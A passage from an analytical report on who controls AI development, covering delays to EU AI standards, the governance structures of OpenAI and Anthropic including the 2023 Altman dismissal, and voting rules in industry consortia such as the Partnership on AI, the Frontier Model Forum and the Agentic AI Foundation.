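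Supporters of consensus can point out that the working group for the only standard to get through agreed unanimously before the boards changed the rules. The boards can reply that the group was six months past its deadline when it agreed, and that the harder drafts were further behind. At the end of 2025, the risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

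CEN has meanwhile made some faster procedures permanent for all its standards. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the formal vote to four weeks and lets working groups begin drafting while members are still voting on whether to start the project. Four weeks is enough for a standards body with full-time staff, but short for a trade union that must first explain the draft to its national members and then persuade them to lobby.

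### Who gained from the delay

Under the original timetable, companies that wanted no rules had little to gain by delaying the standards. The rules for high-risk systems would have applied in August 2026 even if the standards weren't ready, and providers would have had the same duties without a presumption of conformity. The lack of standards was therefore bad for industry, and worst for small firms without large legal departments.

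In November 2025, a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed, as part of a package to simplify digital rules, delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. Under that plan, anyone who delayed a standard would also have delayed those rules. The version the EU adopted in July 2026 sets fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

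The delay left people whom these systems assess for jobs, school places or benefits without the law's protection for another 16 months. It also spared providers the duties for that time, whether or not they planned it. The published explanations are mundane. The secretariat mentioned the many experts who were new to drafting standards, and some of them must have come in through the effort to include more consumer, worker and rights groups. This is uncomfortable for civil society, because the groups that most wanted the law to apply soon also most needed time to read, comment and object.

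The consensus process gave unions and consumer experts years to argue about EN 18286, and the result protects people better than the international standard that was ready in 2023. But the Commission's refusal to accept the international standard contributed more to this than any expert's ability to hold out in a working group. For the remaining drafts, a public-interest group can probably achieve more by sending the Commission a well-argued legal objection before the enquiry than by prolonged opposition in the committee.

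The deadlines also affect the bargaining. As December 2027 approaches, providers will increasingly want finished standards, which should make them more willing to accept a clause they dislike. That would help a patient minority if the deadlines were certain to hold. But the EU has already postponed them once because the standards were late, so a company may reasonably think that waiting is as good as conceding.

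## Safety directors on company boards: OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the people charged with protecting the public could vote, unlike consumer groups on a standards committee, which can only argue. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

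The founders of an AI company usually run the business, but they share control with the investors who fund it and the staff who know how to build its models. Some companies add directors or trustees whose duty is to weigh safety or the public interest against profit. OpenAI and Anthropic gave these people most of the board's seats or the power to choose who fills them. This left investors and staff with too few votes to control the board's decisions, though at OpenAI they still got the outcome they wanted.

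### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control and had no duty to make a profit. Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the new company and committed up to $13 billion, but had no vote on the board. Investors received a notice advising them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs from press reports what happened when the directors used their power.

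At noon on the Friday, all the other directors except the chair, Greg Brockman, told Altman in a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and as a director. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had only a few minutes' notice, publicly backed the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital also pressed for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

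On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told the staff that they stood by the dismissal. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. On Wednesday the board agreed to Altman's return.

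The vote count does not explain this. The board had four members once Altman and Brockman were gone. After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three were still a majority, and only directors could remove a director.

The staff had a de facto veto because they had a very attractive alternative in Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. They also held valuable equity in OpenAI, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out, so they had a financial reason to want the company to survive with Altman in charge. On Friday, the directors' choice meant OpenAI under a new chief executive, but by Monday the staff had threatened to leave, and refusing to reinstate Altman meant an almost empty OpenAI, with Altman leading its former staff at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say. A director who thought Altman needed more oversight could therefore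 reasonably prefer to have him back. The argument that destroying the company might serve the mission was also much weaker, because the staff would have continued the same work elsewhere.

The four directors who gave way were only partly defeated. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board with two new members, and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024. But Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

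### Safety or trust?

The directors' public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it hard for them to do their job. One of their examples was that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. In a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Press reports in 2023 put more weight on safety, and described directors who feared that Altman was selling products too hastily. He had also clashed with one of them, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

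*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a review commissioned by OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI had already taken Altman back, so it had an interest in the review's outcome. The finding is still close to the account of the directors, who had complained about his candour from the first day. Most directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot oversee safety either.

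Fried and Reiter argue that, whatever the motive, Altman's dismissal backfired by the directors' own standards. Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later started competing companies that have no mission directors. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Some of these people might have left anyway, so it is hard to say how many left because of the dismissal.

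### What OpenAI's Foundation can stop

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its work, had to approve the change because they supervise nonprofits. In May 2025, after consulting them, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. It removed the limit on investors' profits, as SoftBank, a large Japanese investor, had wanted, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

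OpenAI's business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. But on safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company at the restructuring, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. A special class of shares lets the Foundation elect every director regardless of its stake. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but only if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. If votes follow shareholdings, Microsoft holds 36% of those votes (27 of 74 points), enough to block any removal on its own. Even a successful removal would achieve little, because the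 Foundation chooses the replacement. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's public purpose and certain major transactions.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over AI models. California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Delaware's statement of no objection give the committee a veto over company actions relating to safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general also define safety and security to include everything the committee's members do and decide in that role, so the company would struggle to argue that a question was outside the committee's authority.

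Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a staff advisory group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release it. Altman therefore has much of the control over the agenda, and the committee has to step in to stop him.

The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors. At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee, and the attorneys general's conditions bar him from the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Because of the overlap, a Foundation veto would usually require directors to overrule a decision they had taken part in. Ellen Aprill, a scholar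 of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, but that directors in this position may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively.

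### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They reportedly left because of disagreements over OpenAI's commercial strategy (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). The rest of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, an option the founders had already taken. When Altman's dismissal alarmed Anthropic's investors and clients, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

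Anthropic described its current structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and began selling shares to the public on 19 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the company's five classes of common stock as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
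| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with the company, for one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In January 2026 only three trustees were in office.

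The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It does not vote on other matters put to shareholders, run the business or set its strategy, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its four directors, a majority of the board, could dismiss him if they voted together. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly, through the directors it elects.

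All voting shareholders elect the other three directors together, but the founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the weight of the founders' share rises to keep that proportion, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Each of the seven founders, including Amodei, has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Four founders can therefore fill these three seats against the wishes of every other shareholder. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes.

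The trust's majority on the board is thin. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an anonymous analysis of the company's charter, pointed out that the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Amodei's vote would have decided the matter, so they could not have passed or blocked a decision on their own. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

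Its directors also do not have to be outsiders. According to Fried and Reiter, in April 2026 they included Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister. By October she held one of the seats elected by ordinary shareholders.

The founders' voting power can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors, while the trust would keep its four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. New owners therefore could not replace all the directors at once.

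### Taking the trust's powers away

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the trust, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. It calls this a "failsafe" and says that the required share would rise over time, but Anthropic did not disclose the figure. Fried calls it a "kill switch" and thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company towards its mission but stop short of provoking investors. It also makes the trustees weaker when investors are wrong.

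Anthropic's charter before its public offering contained no such override. It required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several share classes, to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. The failsafe was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

After the offering, the trust's share has separate conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews, and Stokel-Walker says that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The founders' power to block a change depends on whether their Class F share counts towards the threshold. If it does, they can block any change to the trust, because nobody can reach even a simple majority without their 50.1%. If only ordinary shares count, the founders have just their own holdings, which in February 2026 were slightly less than 2% each, or almost 14% together.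 That would have blocked a change that needed 90% of the votes, but not one that needed 80%. Gioino's title in June described a mission that "Wall Street can veto", but if the Class F share counts, investors now need the founders' support to change the trust.

The two structures give people the power to block the following decisions.

| Decision | Who can block it at OpenAI | Who can block it at Anthropic |
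|---|---|---|
| Electing a director | The Foundation, for every seat | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| An ordinary board decision | Half of the company's directors | The trust's four directors, if they vote together |
| Releasing a model | The Safety and Security Committee | No separate body; the board could presumably intervene |
| A merger or other major transaction | The Foundation, for certain transactions | The founders, if it goes to a vote of all shareholders |
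| Changing the mission body's own powers | The Foundation; the attorneys general can object | The trust, for conversion of its share; perhaps also the founders |

The two companies differ most in who can stop a model's release. OpenAI's committee has a written right to do so, while Anthropic's trust would have to rely on its directors or replace them. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to leave such decisions to Anthropic's board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills.

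### Protections for an outnumbered director

Company lawyers have several ways to protect directors who would lose an ordinary vote. One is a list of *reserved matters*, decisions that need the consent of a particular director, shareholder or committee. OpenAI's safety veto is one example. Anthropic's charter used to have another, covering matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors. These needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the board. The trust's directors held four of the seven seats (57%), so they needed one more vote, and the other three directors could block them only by voting together. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the 61% rule, though loops thinks the investors' agreement may still give their director some powers.

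Fried and Reiter's main example of reserved matters comes from an ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors keep responsibility for the brand's "social mission" but controlled finance and operations itself. In July 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever's securities by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. It later moved the brand into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. The ousted directors are challenging these changes in court. (Fried was an expert witness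 in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.)

Ben & Jerry's directors failed partly because their reserved matters bordered on matters that Unilever controlled, and because the owner could rewrite the rules for board membership. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected on both counts, with a broad definition of safety and the right to choose every director. Reserved matters might also have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023 by giving them a smaller step than dismissing Sam Altman. Hundreds of people threatened to resign over that, but probably far fewer would have done so over a three-month delay to one product. The directors controlled the company and already had the legal power to order such a delay, but they had no established procedure to make it look routine.

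*Separate class votes* protect a member by letting one class of shares decide something alone, however small the class. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's board with 26% of the company, and Anthropic's trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board with no economic stake. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, Anthropic could not add directors without the trust's consent unless the trust elected at least half of them. Four seats out of seven would become at least five out of nine, or six out of eleven, so the trust could not lose its majority this way. Class votes therefore protect well against dilution, but they do not stop staff from leaving, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023 when its nonprofit directors had complete control of their seats.

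Outnumbered directors can also ask for a *right to publish dissent*, which lets them explain a disagreement to people outside the boardroom. Fried and Reiter's comparison of the two companies includes no such right at either. It might have helped at OpenAI, where the directors gave staff little more than a general remark about candour and detailed examples emerged only later. But employees with valuable shares may not have wanted to be persuaded, and a director who publishes confidential information can expect to be sued.

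Without a right to publish their dissent, directors and advisers can still resign in public. Schuett and colleagues describe how nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations made their objection public, but Axon effectively lost its ethics board. A right to publish would let a dissenting director object publicly without resigning.

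### Formal control without money or staff

Many legal scholars doubt that formal control can withstand pressure from the people a company depends on. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, takes Altman's return as evidence that OpenAI had already drifted from its original commitments. It treats employees paid in shares as a particularly strong force for profit, because they want the company to grow and are hard to replace. AI companies also continually need new money, and investors can attach conditions to it, as SoftBank did.

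Competition also weakens mission directors. If they stop a profitable project, engineers can take it to a rival or start their own company. Fried and Reiter conclude that such directors at one or two companies will do little good unless the whole industry has them. The effect depends on how far ahead the company is. A leader that pauses loses some of its lead, while a mid-ranked company mostly loses customers.

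Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* compares how the two companies responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. According to the abstract on LexBlog, OpenAI had the more elaborate mission controls but did not visibly resist, while Anthropic did and risked its business. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. This is only one comparison, and governance rules affect who the leaders are. Anthropic's founders now hold 50.1% of the general votes, which makes it easier for leaders with strong convictions to stay, whether or not those convictions change.

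The counterargument is that written rights affect what people propose. The best evidence is that OpenAI withdrew its December 2024 proposal to end the nonprofit's control because it needed approval from the attorneys general, who had no shares in the company and no staff or technology to withhold. Fried himself complains that having to win over the trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" at Anthropic, which would not happen if the trust had no influence. Goldblatt accepts that rules can make a failure visible and expensive, even if they cannot prevent it.

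People outside the companies cannot easily measure this influence. OpenAI's safety committee might persuade the company to test a model for another month, or managers might run the extra tests because they expect the committee to ask for them. In either case, the public would see only a later release date, which could also have other causes. It would be clearer evidence if the committee publicly refused to approve a release, but a committee that managers take seriously should rarely need to do so.

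OpenAI's own IPO could test the Foundation's powers. Fried told Gioino that if those powers make investors unwilling to pay a reasonable price for the shares, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

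## Industry consortia: equal seats, paid seats and resignation

AI companies also meet their competitors and critics in consortia, membership bodies that publish recommendations, fund research or maintain shared software. A consortium can seldom give its member companies orders, so a nonprofit that joins one is mostly trying to change what companies do voluntarily. The Partnership on AI reserves half its board for nonprofits, while the Frontier Model Forum has only company staff on its board. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, gives a seat to each of the eight members in its most expensive tier, and members of the tier below share one.

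### Half the board

The Partnership on AI was founded in 2016. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft took one seat each, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind shared another, and six people from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined them.

*Transparency and Governance* gives no threshold for board votes. Under simple majority, a board of six company directors and six nonprofit directors needs seven votes to pass a proposal, so each side needs at least one vote from the other and can block anything if it stays united. If only the votes cast count, the nonprofits can no longer block a proposal when one of their directors is absent, because the six company directors can outvote the other five.

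Blocking a decision helps companies more than nonprofits, because companies can keep selling their products during a deadlock, while a nonprofit that joined to change those products gains nothing.

The directors approve the Partnership's overall research plan and each new member (or "Partner"), but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. The companies therefore cannot suppress a recommendation that would cost them money, and the nonprofit directors cannot use their six votes to get a tougher one. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot pay only for the topics it likes, though it could presumably stop giving. *Transparency and Governance* mentions no duty to follow a recommendation and no penalty for ignoring one.

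### Access Now leaves

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 with some scepticism about voluntary principles. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards. Access Now announced its resignation on 13 October 2020.

In its letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that the members' views differed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance.

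The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Two of its founding companies, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology (VentureBeat, *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020). The Partnership had earlier opposed algorithms that assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, which the founding companies were not known for selling. This is consistent with the companies preventing the Partnership from opposing their own products, but two cases are weak evidence.

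Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it chose case by case where a position would have the most impact. She also asked for patience, since it had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images). She said work on fairness had influenced companies too, but declined to name them. Joining a research challenge is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to American police that June, but during mass protests over racial justice, and VentureBeat does not credit the Partnership.

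### When leaving works as a threat

A threat to resign can win a concession if the member is hard to replace and the others need the credibility it brings. Suppose the companies in a consortium would lose 10 points by accepting a nonprofit's demand and 1 point of credibility for each nonprofit that leaves. They will let one go, and probably five, but if eleven are about to leave together, the companies do better to concede. But in a consortium with fifty nonprofits, each would rather keep its own seat and let eleven others risk theirs.

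The companies needed some rights organisations as members, but Access Now was easy to replace. The Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits, so the resignation removed less than 2% of the nonprofit membership. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were also members, and all three had led or supported bans on facial recognition, so the companies could still say they worked with prominent critics of the technology.

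Access Now did not use its resignation to bargain. It made no demands in its letter and accepted that the Partnership's publications could not be brought into line with its views. More governments were considering bans at the time, and Access Now wanted to focus on those efforts. Leaving made sense because Access Now had this alternative, even if its departure put little pressure on the companies that stayed.

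A joint resignation by the nonprofit directors would have put more pressure on the Partnership. The bylaws require equal numbers of nonprofit and for-profit directors, so it would have had to find six replacements or give up its claim to balance. The staff who forced OpenAI to take back Sam Altman could threaten to leave together, and they also had a job offer from Microsoft. Amnesty and the ACLU had no public plan to resign together and may have thought they could do more by staying.

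Roughly five years after its founding, Partnership on AI announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that its board would grow to 18 over three years, that the balance between companies and nonprofits would remain, and that company seats would no longer be only for the founders. A majority on a board of 18 is ten votes and each half has nine, so each can still block the other. But the nonprofits may find a tenth vote more easily, because a bank has less reason than Amazon to defend Amazon's facial recognition. Partnership on AI later appointed directors from the bank Capital One, the ACLU and the University of Pretoria, among others. It also reported that the chair had passed from an Apple executive to one from the BBC.

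The announcement of the new bylaws does not mention Access Now, and none of the changes it describes requires companies to follow recommendations, so the changes are hard to count as a success for Access Now's resignation. The Partnership on AI kept recruiting, and its *Annual Report 24* (2025) gives a total of 128 Partners in 16 countries.

### Companies only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Members must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* also requires a company to publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release. The company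 must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

These conditions are stricter for companies than the Partnership's published rules, but they exclude nearly every university and campaign group. Representatives of the members make up the board that oversees the Forum. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) listed six, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's governance page gives no voting rule, but if the board decides by simple majority, four representatives can pass a proposal and three can block it.

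Outsiders were supposed to have a formal role in the Frontier Model Forum. Its 2023 launch statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* still promised a board that would include academia and civil society. By September 2026 the promise was gone from the Forum's page, and the annual report lists no advisory board.

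Outsiders can contribute expertise. Biosafety specialists from inside and outside the companies meet regularly, and their discussions fed into three papers. One covers which safety test results to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. The Forum describes its approach as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, so outside experts could argue about the categories, but the companies settled their common position.

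Three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also support the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund, alongside the four founding companies. The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund until the Forum took over, after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The outside donors thus lost an administrator that did not answer to the companies, though they may have kept some say in private. The grants do let outsiders produce evidence that is awkward for developers, such as a test of whether AI models can give practical help with virus experiments.

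The Forum's mandate is to share safety information among industry, government and civil society, but only its member firms signed the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange data on Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies argue that the copies may lack safeguards against misuse, but the copying also costs them a lot of money. A director from civil society could have asked how much of this work was about safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the same three companies now plan their own standards body, without government oversight.

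### Seats by fee

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts open-source software that competing companies use and develop together. In December 2025 it formed the Agentic AI Foundation for software that helps AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, work with other systems. The new foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

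The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. Organisations must belong to the Linux Foundation to join, and the fees below are for those that already do.

| Tier | Fee | Governing Board | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most 8 members) | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each | Nominate officers and members of all standing committees |
| Gold | $200,000 | Elect one shared seat | Chair working groups |
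| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None | Propose and chair working groups, nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote | Take part in projects, propose working groups |

All eight Platinum places are taken, so no newcomer can buy a guaranteed seat. Based on the foundation's announcements, the Gold tier had at least 26 members by October 2026. At the listed fees, Gold members together pay at least $5.2 million and get one seat, while the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million and get eight.

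Nonprofits with enough money can buy a vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member in the quarter to October 2026, while the US standards agency NIST and the browser maker Mozilla joined as Associates, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). A Gold fee would equal about half of the European Trade Union Confederation's average annual EU grant for all standards work.

A separate Technical Committee reviews software projects that want to join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed one representative from each Platinum member to the committee. Under the foundation's rules for proposals, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, including those who don't vote, and then the board's approval.

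With eight members, a project needs five votes, so any four members can block it. Absences make blocking easier because the threshold stays at five. If two members miss the vote, any two of the remaining six can block the project, and if three miss it, any one of the remaining five can.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed eight directors in July 2026. Seven came from Platinum members, and one, from the online shopping company Shopify, represented the Gold tier. The eighth Platinum member, the payments company Block, had no director listed. If the board needs a majority of all its directors to approve a decision, four could stop one. Filling Block's seat would raise that number to five, so the vacancy would make decisions easier to stop.

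The Gold director has one of the board's eight votes, but less influence over new projects than that share would normally give. A project reaches the board only after at least five Platinum companies have supported it in the committee. If their directors also vote for it, it has the five votes it needs. The Gold vote matters if one of the five companies withdraws its support, or if Block was one of them while its board seat was empty.

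### Consensus with a vote behind it

Many such bodies aim for consensus and vote only if it fails. The technical charter of LF Networking, a Linux Foundation project outside AI, has typical wording. The project "aims to operate as a consensus based community", but if a decision needs a vote, each voting member has one vote and at least half of the members must be present. The others can therefore outvote a lone objector, as in the UN General Assembly.

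The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, which develops tools for testing AI systems, has a similar rule with a higher quorum. Only representatives of its Premier members vote, and two-thirds of them must be present for any decision. If there were nine, six would have to attend, so four could prevent a decision by staying away. Voting a proposal down by simple majority would take five. Four could also block a change to the charter, which needs two-thirds of all Premier representatives, according to the Foundation.

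A cheaper membership tier can also include a board seat but exclude members from the offices that set the agenda. At the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), the Linux Foundation's older AI body, General members have representatives on the board, but only Premier members can supply the chair and the treasurer.

The Linux Foundation itself holds a veto in some of these bodies. The board of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports software that researchers use to build AI models, can amend its charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval. The agreement for the Linux Foundation's *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund* contains the same condition. This could protect members in the cheaper tiers, since the largest payers cannot rewrite the rules by themselves, but only if the Linux Foundation is willing to refuse them.

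### What members can trade

| Subject | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Companies cannot tie their main funding to a programme | Member fees, with outside donors in the AI Safety Fund | Platinum members have influence over it |
| Work programme | Both halves of the board approve the overall plan | The companies' board oversees it | The committee and the board admit projects |
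| Wording | Staff write position papers with members' contributions | Outside experts advise | Working groups draft proposals, and every tier can join |
| Publication | Directors cannot dictate what a project recommends | Member firms work out what to share | Technical Committee meetings are open and recorded |

Directors at the Partnership could plausibly trade support over the work programme and new members. For example, the nonprofit directors could support a plan that the companies want if it includes a project on surveillance. They could not promise in return that the project would reach a mild conclusion, because directors do not decide conclusions.

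The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members can trade votes on more issues. In April 2026, the foundation's *Members* page listed influence over the budget, strategy and new projects among their benefits. Two Platinum members could therefore support each other's projects, though they would still need three more votes in the committee. A nonprofit without a vote can still propose a project, since applicants don't have to be members. It can also join the working group on governance, risk and regulation and influence the wording there, but it has no vote to trade.

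The closest thing to a visible exchange came in January 2026, when two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched a shared way for AI agents to display interactive features such as forms and charts inside a conversation. It drew on OpenAI's design and became an official extension of the protocol Anthropic had started. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance, which he has an interest in praising. Both companies also gained from software that worked in each other's products, so they might have agreed without neutral governance.

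Members' votes are mostly private. The charter of LF Edge (2021), another Linux Foundation project outside AI, keeps board meetings closed unless the board decides otherwise. The charter of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source cloud software, instead lets the public watch most board meetings and requires published minutes. The Agentic AI Foundation opens its Technical Committee to observers and gives written reasons when it declines a project. The Partnership names its members but, as VentureBeat noted in 2020, rarely discloses which of them contributed to a position paper. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its nonprofit directors have ever used their power to block, and Access Now's letter doesn't mention any votes.

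## One company's dissent and the White House accord of 2026

In 2026, the White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that they had to find industry consensus before the government would get involved in their proposed AI safety authority. A consortium can go ahead without a company that dislikes its plans, but this condition would have let one large company keep the government out by refusing to agree. Meta, which also develops AI models, publicly rejected industry-wide coordination on 15 September. Two weeks later, all four companies signed a much weaker agreement, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly drafted.

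### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

The authority's best-known advocate was Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind until August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 14 July he published an essay and explained it in an interview with Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

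In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American financial firms, which help to fund it and have representatives on its board. It reports to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

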